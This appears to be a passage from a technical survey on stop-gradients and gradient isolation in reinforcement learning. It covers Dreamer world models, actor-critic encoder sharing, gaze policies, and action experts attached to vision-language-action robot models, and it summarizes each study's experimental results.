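Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from recorded experience and train an actor and critic on sequences the model generates. The first version, in *Dream to Control* (2019), sends the actor's gradient back through the simulated steps to the actions but holds the world model's parameters fixed. Otherwise, the actor's loss could train the model to predict higher rewards for the same actions, through a gradient much like the extra terms in a shared encoder. The second version, in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), also keeps the model fixed while the actor and critic train, so neither one's gradients affect its features.

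The third version, DreamerV3, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the actor's loss at each step is

−sg(A) log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action and A measures how much better the simulated outcome was than the critic expected. With the stop-gradient, the loss can make the action more or less likely but cannot change A directly.

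Some reward-related gradients do reach DreamerV3's world model. One ablation stops the gradients of reward and value prediction from shaping the model's features, which implies that the standard agent lets them through. These losses push predictions towards their targets, whether high or low, so they don't train the model to predict inflated returns for the actor, as the actor's own objective could. In the ablations, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs.

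Holding the world model's parameters fixed while the actor trains does not correct the model's errors, but new experience can. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a large reward for some movement, and the actor learns to make it. When the agent tries the movement in the real environment, it doesn't get the large reward, and the result is added to the recorded experience. The world model's own loss is now large for the movement the actor was exploiting, so training lowers the false prediction. The data the actor collects therefore helps correct the model. DayDreamer, described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), runs this loop on physical robots. However, the agent must first make the mistake in reality, which may be expensive or dangerous.

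### Exploitation in simulators from 2025 and 2026

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured the problem in a battle game with two teams of five heroes. The policy trained only inside a learned simulator, in episodes of 1,400 time steps, compared with the 16 or so that Dreamer agents typically imagine. At first, training repeatedly collapsed, with the policy reaching about 30 wins in 60 real games and then falling to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measurement inside the simulator tracked the decline. Simulated reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, while real kills correlated at 0.84. The policy was learning to avoid fights, which scored well because the simulator penalized deaths and gave too much reward for safe play.

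The simulator accurately predicted tower falls in the games it had trained on, but in the final policy's games it predicted 1.79 times as many as really happened. Kieto then kept retraining it on the policy's newest real games, which lowered the ratio to 1.16. To test whether this helped the policy, Kieto froze the old and retrained simulators and trained the same starting policy in each, with two runs per simulator. Policies trained in the old simulator won 49.0% of their real games, and those trained in the retrained one won 58.2%. This is good evidence that new data makes a simulator safer to train in, since nothing else differed.

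Retraining the simulator did not stop the collapses. In a separate test with one run per variant, removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. The full system used both changes and updated its reference policy only when a new policy won more real games. It won 70.2% of its games from one side of the map, but that side has a large advantage. The opponent's policy wins every game from that side when it plays against itself, and no policy tested won any from the other side.

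Selecting policies by their results in real games also introduced a small version of the bias that comes from picking the action that looks best. The policy that looked best before the loop began won 45% of the games used to compare candidates, but only 34% of games not used for any selection.

Dreamer 4 cannot repair its simulator in this way because it learns the game Minecraft entirely from recordings of human players. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, use several other safeguards:

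- During practice in the simulator, they update only the small policy and value heads and freeze the large network that generates the game.
- A penalty discourages the policy from straying far from a frozen copy that imitates the human players.
- The world model's internal values cannot draw on the task description, so its predictions depend on the agent's actions and not directly on its current goal.
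- Half the training examples show a player completing a task, but the simulator's prediction loss omits that half to avoid "optimistic generations".

The last safeguard blocks influence through the training data, since a simulator trained mostly on successes would predict success too often. In 1,000 real games of an hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It consistently did better than the version that only imitated humans, so any simulator errors it exploited did not cancel the benefit of practice. The success rates don't measure how much the simulator overestimated the agent's performance. Fine-tuning the whole network improved results slightly more, but required keeping the prediction losses on to preserve the simulator.

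Severe exploitation can be avoided. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses gradients to improve a planned sequence of actions inside a learned simulator. On one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs. The paper attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up.

### Keeping image reconstruction away from attention

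Gradients from a world model's own losses can also do harm. An image reconstruction loss counts every pixel, so a busy background can take up more of the model's capacity than the small robot in front of it. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) adds an attention module that selects which parts of the image the simulator should track. The module has two losses of its own, one for predicting the agent's action from the change between two frames and one that favours content that stays similar from frame to frame. The rest of the model receives the attention through a stop-gradient, so neither the reconstruction loss nor the simulator's prediction loss can train the module's parameters. Both losses still train the image encoder, whose features the module uses, so they can influence the attention indirectly.

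The arrangement was tested on two simulated robots, with either a plain background or random video frames behind the robot. Each score is the average of three runs, and the maximum score is 1,000.

| Losses that train the attention | Walker, plain | Walker, video | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own only (StarWM) | 952 | 873 | 752 | 466 |
| Its own, prediction and reconstruction | 811 | 181 | 642 | 182 |
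| Prediction only | 943 | 135 | 881 | 199 |

With video backgrounds, StarWM depended on its stop-gradients. Without them, the attention spread almost evenly over the whole image and no longer selected anything. On the plain background, the cheetah did better with attention trained only on the prediction loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that diffuse attention does no harm when there is nothing to filter out.

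In another test, actions changed a geometric shape shown in front of random video frames. All five gradient arrangements tested preserved the shape's colour, size and form almost perfectly. The shape was both the easiest thing to reconstruct and the thing that the actions controlled, so the losses did not conflict, unlike in the cases where isolation mattered.

The robot experiments do not show which stop-gradient was essential, because the second row removes both at once. The even spread of attention suggests it was the one that blocks the reconstruction gradient. A version that kept the attention's own losses and blocked only that gradient would have settled the question, but Zhang and colleagues ran it only on the shapes, where nothing made a difference.

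Isolation also can't help when the attention's own losses favour the wrong thing. A video that plays in order stays similar from frame to frame, just as the robot does. StarWM scored 309 on a pole-balancing task with such a video in the background. Adding a loss that trained the attention to predict reward raised its score to 771.

### Letting the policy influence the simulator

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) argue in *Policy-shaped prediction* that a world model can be too separate from the policy. If it trains without regard to the policy, it may spend its capacity on details that are easy to predict but useless for acting. In their test, the background is a grid of coloured squares that depends only on the time and the agent's last action. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the background accurately but lost track of the robot.

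Their remedy measures how much the policy's output would change if each pixel changed. It averages this sensitivity over each object in the image and uses it to weight the reconstruction loss. If W is the normalized sensitivity, the weight on a pixel is

0.9W + 0.1

The policy therefore influences which errors count most, but the loss still compares the reconstruction with the real image, so the model isn't rewarded for predicting that the policy will succeed, as it would be if it were trained on the actor's loss. The method roughly doubled performance with the difficult backgrounds and, without distractions, did about as well as existing methods, though results varied a lot between runs.

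It also uses a stop-gradient in an unusual way, to help remove information about the agent's previous action from the image features. A small head is trained to recover the action from those features, and the stop-gradient keeps this training from making the action easier to recover. A separate step subtracts the gradient of the head's loss from the encoder's update, which pushes the encoder to discard that information. The features don't need to contain the action because the simulator already receives it directly.

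Coupling the simulator to the policy in this way can reinforce the policy's mistakes. If the policy ignores an object that matters, the simulator is trained less to model it, and the policy is then less likely to learn that it matters. Hutson and colleagues found that training could get stuck with a bad policy and a bad simulator when regions the policy ignored received too little weight. The constant 0.1 keeps some of the simulator's training independent of the policy.

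## Policy and value learning on a shared network

On-policy agents learn only from experience that their current policy has just collected, and many use one encoder for both the policy and a value function. The policy head outputs the probability of each action. The value head outputs V(s), an estimate of future reward from state s, which the agent needs only for training. In PPO, a widely used on-policy method, the agent compares the outcome of each action with V's prediction, and the difference is the action's advantage. The policy loss makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it limits how far one batch can push the policy. The loss treats the advantage as a constant, as in DreamerV3, so it doesn't have the extra gradient terms of off-policy actors. But the policy and value losses both train the encoder, and features that help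 one can hurt the other.

### Why the two losses favour different features

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the problem with Ninja, one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Two levels open with the same layout on different backgrounds, and the correct action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward, 10 points, comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.999, the two openings are worth 9.76 and 9.51. The network can predict both values correctly only if it recognises the level, for example by its background colour. In a new level that colour is meaningless, and a policy that depends on it may fail.

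The value function's features can also leave out what the policy needs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward, it needs to know how many parts remain. An encoder with little capacity may not be able to represent both.

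Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the shared network trains on

policy loss + α × value loss

where α is a weight that the engineer picks. Suppose the policy loss would raise some shared weight at a rate of 0.2 and the value loss would lower it at a rate of 1. With α = 0.5, the weight falls at a rate of 0.3, against the policy's interest. With α = 0.1, it rises at 0.1, but the value loss now has a fifth of its earlier influence on the encoder. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, point out that interference remains a risk however well the engineer chooses α. Sharing also all but forces both losses to make the same number of passes over each batch of data, although the value function can usually make more passes before it overfits.

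### Letting the value gradient in only at intervals

Phasic Policy Gradient, or PPG, uses two networks and alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the policy network trains on PPO's policy loss and the value network on its own prediction error, with one pass each over every new batch. Neither loss reaches the other network. This repeats for 32 batches, and the agent stores the observations and value targets.
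2. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value head on the policy network learns to predict the stored targets, in six passes over all 32 batches. Its gradient trains the whole policy network. A penalty keeps the action probabilities close to what they were before the phase began. The value network also trains further.

The extra head is used only to bring value features into the policy network, while the penalty limits the damage to the policy.

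PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly all 16 Procgen games. PPO with two separate networks and no auxiliary phase did far worse than ordinary PPO, so Cobbe and colleagues consider shared features critical in these games. Running auxiliary phases too often also hurt performance, probably because each one disturbs the policy. PPG nearly always needed only one policy pass per batch, whereas PPO did best with three, apparently because the extra passes helped its value function.

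Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version of PPG. They placed a stop-gradient at the last shared layer to block the value gradient during the policy phase, and removed the stop-gradient during the auxiliary phase. This version performed almost as well as the two-network version with about half the parameters. Most of PPG's benefit therefore came from controlling when the value gradient reaches the encoder, and under what constraint. *DNA* (2022) is similar but transfers value features after every batch.

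### Replacing the value gradient

In Raileanu and Fergus's agent, DAAC, the value gradient never reaches the policy network. A policy network trained on the policy loss alone had failed in experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, so Raileanu and Fergus give it another source of features, an extra head that predicts the advantage of each action. The advantage compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour, so it should depend less on the length of the level than the value does. The advantages are computed from the estimates of a separate value network and used both as weights in the policy loss and as targets for the extra head.

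IDAAC adds an adversarial loss. A small discriminator network receives the features of two observations from one episode and learns to predict which came first. The encoder learns to make the discriminator uncertain, which discourages features that reveal how much of the level is left. The discriminator's loss updates only the discriminator, and the encoder's loss updates only the encoder. If the encoder's loss also updated the discriminator, training could reduce that loss by making the discriminator less accurate.

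After training on 200 levels of each game, the agents had these average scores over ten runs, with PPO at 100:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG was better on the levels it had trained on, and the isolated agents were better on new ones, as the argument about level-specific features predicts. The adversarial loss added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. In four games, Raileanu and Fergus also trained the policy network to predict the value instead of the advantage, and tried a single network that predicted both. Both versions did worse than DAAC on new levels, which is their best evidence that the value gradient itself does harm. They also found that PPO agents with a larger value error generalised better, but those agents had trained on more levels, which could explain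 both the larger error and the better generalisation. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC to help its policy work on new tasks.

Most games may not need fully separate policy and value networks. *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, by Nafi, Ali and Hsu, compared four designs built from a network with 15 convolutional layers. Sharing the first ten layers gave the best typical score on new Procgen levels, ahead of sharing only five. Full separation had a slightly higher mean score but took 5 to 10 GPU hours instead of 3 to 5. It was clearly necessary only in Plunder, which shows a countdown bar on the screen. The bar helps predict the remaining reward, and the policy in the partly shared network attended to all of it. Only the fully separate design had an advantage head, so the comparison does not perfectly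 isolate the effect of separation.

### What separate encoders learn

Garcin and colleagues measured what each encoder learns in PPO, PPG and DCPG, with shared and with separate encoders. DCPG is a variant of PPG from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that uses delayed value targets. They trained agents on Procgen, with 200 levels per game, and on simulated robots with videos playing over the image.

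Their measure is mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. After training, they estimated it from 4,096 time steps per agent. The next table shows how PPO's features on Procgen changed when the actor and critic had separate encoders.

| Information in the features about | Actor, compared with shared | Critic, compared with shared |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
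| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's encoder specialised in the level and in how situations follow one another, and the actor's in actions. This broad pattern appeared in all three algorithms. Garcin and colleagues also prove a bound that links the first row to generalisation. If Z is the actor's features, L the training level, n the number of training levels and D the width of the range of possible returns, then

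average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² × I(Z; L) / n)

With 200 levels and one nat of information (about 1.44 bits), the gap is at most a tenth of D. The bound guarantees a small gap when the actor's features carry little information about the level, but features that carry a lot can still generalise well. With separate encoders, PPG's actor extracted 75.5% of the available information about the level, against 52.3% for PPO's, and PPG still performed well. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to PPG's auxiliary phase, which learns from 32 batches at once and so favours value features that hold across many levels.

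Separate encoders improved PPO's scores on both training and new levels, and beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. This conflicts with Cobbe and colleagues' report that separate networks failed. The training schedule may explain the conflict, because the separate critic made nine passes over each batch and the actor one, while the shared network made three for both. The gain therefore can't be credited to separating the gradients alone. Adding IDAAC's advantage prediction had no noticeable effect in these experiments, which casts some doubt on how much it contributes.

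### How a separate critic changes the data

Surprisingly, the table shows that the separate actor's features held 37% more information about future reward than the shared encoder's, even though the actor received no gradient from the value loss. When Garcin and colleagues applied extra losses only to the critic, the actor's features often changed too, in the same direction but less strongly.

With separate networks and optimizers, the critic could affect the actor only through the advantages. PPO computes them from one-step errors

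δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and γ the discount factor. The advantage is δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ and so on, with λ usually 0.95. If the critic overrates only the next situation by 1 point, the advantage rises by about 0.05. If it overrates every situation that follows, the advantage rises by nearly 1. The policy then moves towards that part of the game, and the next batch contains more of it.

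Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations for the change in the actor's features. The critic might steer the policy towards observations that contain more information about value, or the advantages might train the actor's encoder to extract more of the information already there. To distinguish between these, they divided the information in the features by the information in the raw observations. With separate encoders, the observations contained more information about value, but the fraction that PPO's actor extracted rose only from 89.3% to 90.1%. This favours the first explanation, in which the critic affects the actor's features by changing the data.

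Garcin and colleagues found the same when they gave the critic an extra loss, MICo, which arranges features by differences in value. This test is cleaner because the number of training passes stayed the same. The observations again held more information about value, and the fraction the actor extracted did not change significantly. The agent performed worse, which they attribute to the biased data. Training the actor to predict advantages at the same time reduced the value information in the observations and sharply improved performance.

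The second explanation may still hold for other kinds of information. With MICo on the critic, the fraction of level information that the actor extracted rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, even though the policy doesn't choose the level and the information available hardly changed. The actor's encoder must have changed, perhaps because it was learning from different data. In PPG and DCPG, the auxiliary phase transfers value features directly, so the test cannot distinguish between the explanations.

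A critic can also distort an actor's training without any change in features. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) examines agents that train in easy and hard environments at once, with a critic that cannot distinguish between them. The critic learns roughly the average value, so the results of ordinary behaviour in the easy environment exceed its estimate, while those of good behaviour in the hard one can fall below it. Training can then reinforce mediocre actions and discourage useful ones.

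### A gaze policy that damaged its own vision

A policy can also share its encoder with an image classifier. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built a vision system that views an image in four glimpses, each sharp at the centre and blurred towards the edge. A backbone processes each glimpse and a memory combines them. A task head reads the memory to classify the image or label its regions, and a policy head reads it to choose where to look next. The reward for each choice is the resulting drop in the task loss. A stop-gradient between the memory and the policy head confines the policy loss to that head, so only the task loss trains the backbone and memory.

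Removing the stop-gradient lowered task performance on all four datasets. The first two columns show accuracy in percent, and the last two show the overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.

| Training | Digit among letters | ImageNet | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop-gradient | 99.3 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Without | 98.8 | 25.5 | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Without, small policy head | 95.1 | 61.4 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
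| Without, entropy target | 99.3 | 61.9 | 23.8 | 23.5 |

After checking several other explanations for the drop, Hassler and colleagues were left with the policy gradient itself. Poor choices of where to look could account for little of the drop, because the first glimpse is always at the centre of the image, and after that glimpse alone the ImageNet model scored 21.4% without the stop-gradient and 52.1% with it. Joint gradient clipping was not the main cause either, because the model fell behind before clipping appeared in the training logs, and switching clipping off in an earlier set of runs didn't help. The optimizer's running averages also hadn't grown enough to slow learning much.

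This gradient arrived in rare, large bursts. For one chosen location, its size at the memory is at most

k × |r| × ‖J‖ × √2 × (1 − p)

where k is a constant set by the loss weight and batch size, r the standardised reward, p the probability that the policy gave the location, and ‖J‖ a measure of how strongly the policy head amplifies changes in the memory. Within a few epochs, the policy became almost certain of each choice, so p was usually close to 1 and the gradient close to 0. Occasionally the policy drew an unlikely location, and then ‖J‖ determined the size of the gradient. On ImageNet, ‖J‖ grew from 137 to 22,982 during training. Between 0.2% and 1.4% of the choices supplied 34% to 55% of the total gradient, and in the worst batch the policy gradient was 140 times as large as the task gradient.

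The cosine between the policy and value gradients was close to zero in a typical batch, so gradient surgery, which removes only opposing components, would have removed little. Making the policy loss ten times smaller only delayed the decline.

Two changes that kept the policy less certain worked much better. One replaced the policy head with a single layer of 129 parameters, which also limits ‖J‖. The other adjusted a randomness bonus to hold the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, at 3.5 nats. Both recovered all of the lost performance on ImageNet and 80% to 92% of it on the two region-labelling datasets, though the small head did worse on the digits. In many batches, runs with these changes sent more policy gradient into the backbone than the failing runs did, but at a steadier rate. This suggests that the bursts did the damage, although most of these results came from single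 runs and Hassler and colleagues could not determine which property of the bursts was harmful.

Even with the stop-gradient, the policy affected the backbone through the data, because the backbone and memory adapted to the glimpses that the policy chose. On ImageNet, the fully trained system reached 68.5% with its own policy, while a system trained on random locations reached only 66.3% when given the same learned locations at test time. When tested on random locations, the system trained with a policy fell to 63.3%, slightly below the system trained on random locations.

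### Encoders trained without reward gradients

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Stooke, Lee and colleagues block the policy and value gradients from the encoder and train it instead with a loss that uses neither rewards nor actions. For each observation in a batch, the network learns to pick out the observation that came a few steps later in the same episode, with the other examples' later observations as wrong answers. Randomly shifting the images makes the task harder to solve by matching pixels.

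On six simulated control tasks, this encoder did about as well as, or better than, one trained on the agent's own losses. It helped most where rewards were rare. In a laser-tag game, an agent that learned only from rewards almost never tagged an opponent by chance, so its score stayed at zero. The isolated encoder could still learn what opponents looked like.

In a maze task, the agent rarely saw the goal, and the isolated encoder did slightly worse than ordinary training. Stooke and colleagues then sampled its training examples with a probability proportional to

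1 + R

where R is the discounted sum of the absolute rewards that followed. The encoder now trained more often on scenes that led to the goal, and the agent did better than with ordinary training. Reward still sent no gradient to the encoder, but it influenced the features by changing which examples the encoder learned from.

The isolated encoder matched ordinary training in only five of eight Atari games, and did notably worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. In those two games, training the encoder with both the same loss and the reward-based gradients improved on ordinary training, so the encoder had needed something from the gradients that were blocked. Performance in Space Invaders also improved when Stooke and colleagues used the loss only to pretrain the encoder on 100,000 steps of random play, then trained it with the agent's own losses.

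## Robot action modules attached to a pretrained vision-language model

The encoders described so far mostly started from random weights. Many robot policies instead start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text to recognise objects and understand written requests. Roboticists call these policies vision-language-action models. Engineers start from a vision-language model to use its knowledge, but training it to move a robot may damage that knowledge. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works in this and related fields.

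A vision-language model produces tokens, small units of text, one at a time. The first vision-language-action model, RT-2, also expressed its actions as tokens, but this is slow. π0-FAST, a later policy that uses compressed action tokens, needs about 750 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to produce one second of movement. Many newer systems therefore add a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs continuous quantities such as joint angles. The expert usually starts from random weights, and its early gradients could disturb the pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone. Blocking these gradients from reaching the backbone is now common practice, but a controlled test from November 2026 suggests that it often does more harm than good.

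### How the action expert learns

Kadam and Parsa describe flow matching as the current default for action experts in leading systems. The expert outputs a chunk of future actions all at once. In training, the software mixes the true chunk a with random noise ε:

aₜ = ta + (1 − t)ε

where t lies between 0 and 1. The expert receives the mixture and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the true actions. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Suppose the action is a single number, with a true value of 2 and noise of −1. At t = 0.5 the expert receives 0.5 and should output 3. To control a robot, the expert starts from pure noise and takes perhaps ten small steps in the directions it predicts. If every prediction is 3, ten steps of 0.1 × 3 lead from −1 to 2.

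To choose sensible actions, the expert also needs the camera images and the instruction, which it gets from the backbone, usually through attention. Each token in a layer has a query, a key and a value. The expert compares its queries with the backbone's keys to set how much weight each part of the image and instruction gets, then uses these attention weights to average the backbone's values, which carry the content.

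### Stop-gradients on keys and values

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, made the blocked version of this design popular. Their backbone contains a language model of about 2 billion parameters, and their action expert has 300 million. Both have 18 layers. The expert attends to the backbone at every layer, but the backbone never attends to the expert, so the expert's loss can reach the backbone only through the keys and values that the expert reads. They put a stop-gradient on both. With the subscript a for the action expert and b for the backbone, the expert's attention scores on backbone tokens and its attention output are

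scores = Qₐ sg(K_b)ᵀ

output = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa Vₐ

where P_ab and P_aa are the attention weights on the backbone's tokens and on the expert's own. A stop-gradient on the keys alone would still let the flow-matching loss train the backbone through the values. With both in place, the loss can train the queries Qₐ, so the expert can learn where to look but cannot change what it finds there.

Driess and colleagues call this restriction sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions itself. A pretrained model's features may encode that there is a spoon on the table without encoding its position precisely enough for a gripper. If the flow-matching loss is the only loss that depends on the actions, blocking its gradient leaves the backbone no training signal for learning that precision. Freezing the backbone creates the same problem, and Driess and colleagues report 0%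 performance for a policy trained that way.

The backbone is trained on a discrete version of the action expert's targets, which substitutes for the gradient from the expert. The FAST tokenizer produces this version by compressing each chunk of actions with a discrete cosine transform, rounding the result and merging frequent patterns into tokens. The backbone learns to predict these tokens as if they were text. The robot uses only the expert's continuous output when it is operating.

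An attention mask keeps the two versions of the actions separate during training. Without it, the expert could copy the answer from the FAST tokens, and a stop-gradient would not prevent this because the copying happens in the forward pass. The mask also keeps the tokens from reading the expert's input, which contains the true actions mixed with noise. HybridVLA, an earlier design, lets its action tokens read such input, and it did much worse on one of the real-robot tasks.

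As with actors and critics, isolation also removes the need to balance the losses on the shared part. The training objective is the token loss plus α times the flow-matching loss, and Driess and colleagues set α to 1. Despite the name "knowledge insulation", the gradient block cannot guarantee that the backbone keeps what it learned from the web. The action-token loss still trains the whole backbone on robot data, so it could also overwrite that knowledge.

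### Language following and training speed on real robots

Driess and colleagues tested their recipe against several alternatives, mainly on real robots. The main ones differ in three ingredients:

| Policy | Expert's gradient reaches backbone | Action tokens | Vision-language data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Insulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint training, robot data only | Yes | Yes | No |
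| π0 | Yes | No | No |
| π0-FAST | No expert | Yes | No |

The vision-language data consists of tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them. Mixing it into robot training continues to train the backbone on skills it learned in pretraining.

In one task, the robot had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, put the requested objects in it and close it. Knowledge Insulation clearly did best. Joint training and π0 had trouble following the instructions. π0-FAST followed them well, but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. When clearing a table, π0 sometimes ignored the instruction, for example picking up trash when told to move a spoon.

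The benefit of the stop-gradient was less consistent on the table-clearing task. Joint training also performed well in models trained on one type of robot, but in models trained on many types, it completed less of the task than Knowledge Insulation did. When the training data included vision-language data, the jointly trained model could follow instructions well even without the stop-gradient. Removing that data hurt instruction following most in the jointly trained model, so the vision-language data and the stop-gradient seem to be partly interchangeable ways to protect this ability. The vision-language data was particularly important for objects absent from the robot data.

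Knowledge Insulation also trained faster than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance on the table-clearing task. π0 lacks both the action tokens and the stop-gradient, but most of the speedup probably comes from the tokens. π0-FAST, which uses action tokens and has no action expert whose gradients could be blocked, learned about as fast as Knowledge Insulation. Training on both versions of the actions takes about 20% more computation per step, but the faster learning more than makes up for this.

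On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks with unseen objects and surroundings, the scores were closer, at 0.55 for Knowledge Insulation, 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each with an error of ±0.09. These ranges overlap, so the results are only weak evidence of an advantage. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, Knowledge Insulation set records on two groups of tasks but scored 85.8% on the longest ones, compared with 94.5% for another method, OpenVLA-OFT. The team's own real-world tasks had only ten episodes per policy, so moderate differences there are uncertain too.

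### Why coupled policies ignore instructions

Physical Intelligence, the company behind Knowledge Insulation, hypothesizes that gradients from the new expert interfere with the pretrained vision-language model's existing ability to attend to language, so the policy first learns to rely on other patterns in the data. Another comparison by Driess and colleagues is consistent with this hypothesis. A policy that generates continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, adding only small untrained input and output layers, followed language better than π0.

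*APT* (2026) attributes poor instruction following more to the data. A typical robot recording pairs hundreds of camera frames with a single instruction, so a policy can often predict the next action from the images alone. *APT* first trains the action expert on images and actions without language, then trains it jointly with the backbone. Policies trained this way generalised to new instructions substantially better than those whose expert started from random weights. A pretrained expert may send less disruptive gradients, as Physical Intelligence's hypothesis would predict, but it may also be less likely to learn shortcuts during joint training. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policies trained with gradient isolation still sometimes ignore instructions, probably because of correlations in the data.

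Other teams have also blocked gradients from the action expert to the backbone, but without testing the block's effect separately. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) first train a policy for laboratory work on action tokens, then attach an expert with its gradients blocked. The policy had the highest average success rate in their simulated tests, 71.1% against 63.3% for π0. They say that letting the gradients through made the backbone's features less reliable for the expert to attend to, but they give no figures for a version without the block.

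### Testing the block with and without action tokens

Driess and colleagues left one informative combination out of their comparisons, an isolated expert on a backbone that is not trained on action tokens. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with blocked and coupled gradients, each with and without action tokens. They also list two recent driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that isolate or freeze the backbone without training it on action tokens, so the missing combination is used in practice.

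The main experiments concern driving. The backbone is a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Given camera images and the car's recent path, it writes a short rationale that states, for example, which road users matter and how the car should respond. The expert then outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and steering curvature, covering the next 6.4 seconds. When token training is on, the backbone also learns to predict 128 tokens that encode the same future path.

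The design removes several possible confounds. The expert has no access to the future-path tokens, and the car never uses them when driving. Switching off the token loss does not increase the weight of the backbone's other losses. All four versions still train on vision-language tasks and rationales, which make up part of the data. Within each training schedule, the blocked and coupled versions share starting weights and optimizer settings.

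The first test is open-loop, so the model predicts the path in a recorded scene but does not drive. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. With action tokens, blocking the gradient made little difference, and the isolated model was slightly more accurate on the 1,434 ordinary scenes. Without tokens, coupling reduced the error by about 26% on those scenes and about 24% on 273 unusual ones. These results support the condition set by Driess and colleagues, that blocking considerably harms prediction unless the backbone learns about actions from tokens.

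### Driving in simulation

In closed-loop tests, the model drives a simulated car, and its decisions determine what it encounters next. Hancock and colleagues used 827 scenes with five attempts each and measured progress along the route. They also compared three training schedules. In concurrent training, the backbone and the expert train together for 300,000 steps. In the other two schedules, one of them trains alone for the first 100,000 steps.

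| Schedule | Isolated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Isolated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

Under concurrent training, coupling helped whether or not the backbone learned action tokens. Starting from the isolated model without tokens, adding coupling raised progress by 0.176 and adding tokens raised it by 0.175. Adding both gave 0.703, which is between the roughly 0.776 expected if the two benefits were fully independent and the roughly 0.60 expected if one could completely replace the other. The two signals are therefore partial substitutes.

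The gain from coupling with tokens is harder to explain, because the same two models were about equally accurate in open-loop tests. Those tests use recorded scenes, which contain only situations that the original driver reached. A car that controls itself also has to recover from its own small errors. The backbone may learn features that help with this from the expert's gradient, but Hancock and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

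The result changes when the backbone trains first, which is closest to how π0.5 (the successor to π0) and other recent robot models learn. In this setup, isolated and coupled models trained with tokens made the same progress. By the time the expert is attached, the backbone has had 100,000 steps to learn about actions from the tokens, so the expert's gradient may add less.

The expert-first schedule tests whether coupling is harmful because the expert starts out untrained. If so, training the expert first should improve coupled training. Instead, the coupled model with tokens did worse than under concurrent training, and the one without tokens did about the same. These comparisons are less controlled than those within a row, because the schedules give each part a different amount of training. Under the expert-first schedule, the backbone receives 200,000 updates instead of 300,000. Still,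 the driving experiments show no sign that gradients from a randomly initialised expert do lasting damage.

### Collisions and written rationales

Progress alone favours coupling, but the at-fault collision rates, in percent, do not:

| Schedule | Isolated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Isolated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 8.7 | 9.0 | 18.7 | 12.7 |
| Backbone first | 7.6 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
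| Expert first | 6.1 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 13.9 |

With tokens, the isolated models caused fewer collisions in both staged schedules. The backbone-first pair is the study's strongest evidence for blocking the gradient. The coupled car left the road or caused a collision in 28.2% of attempts, against 20.3% for the isolated car. Both cars made the same progress and drove almost the same distance, about 129 metres on average, so the coupled car did not have more opportunities to crash. Without tokens, the isolated models caused more collisions in every schedule.

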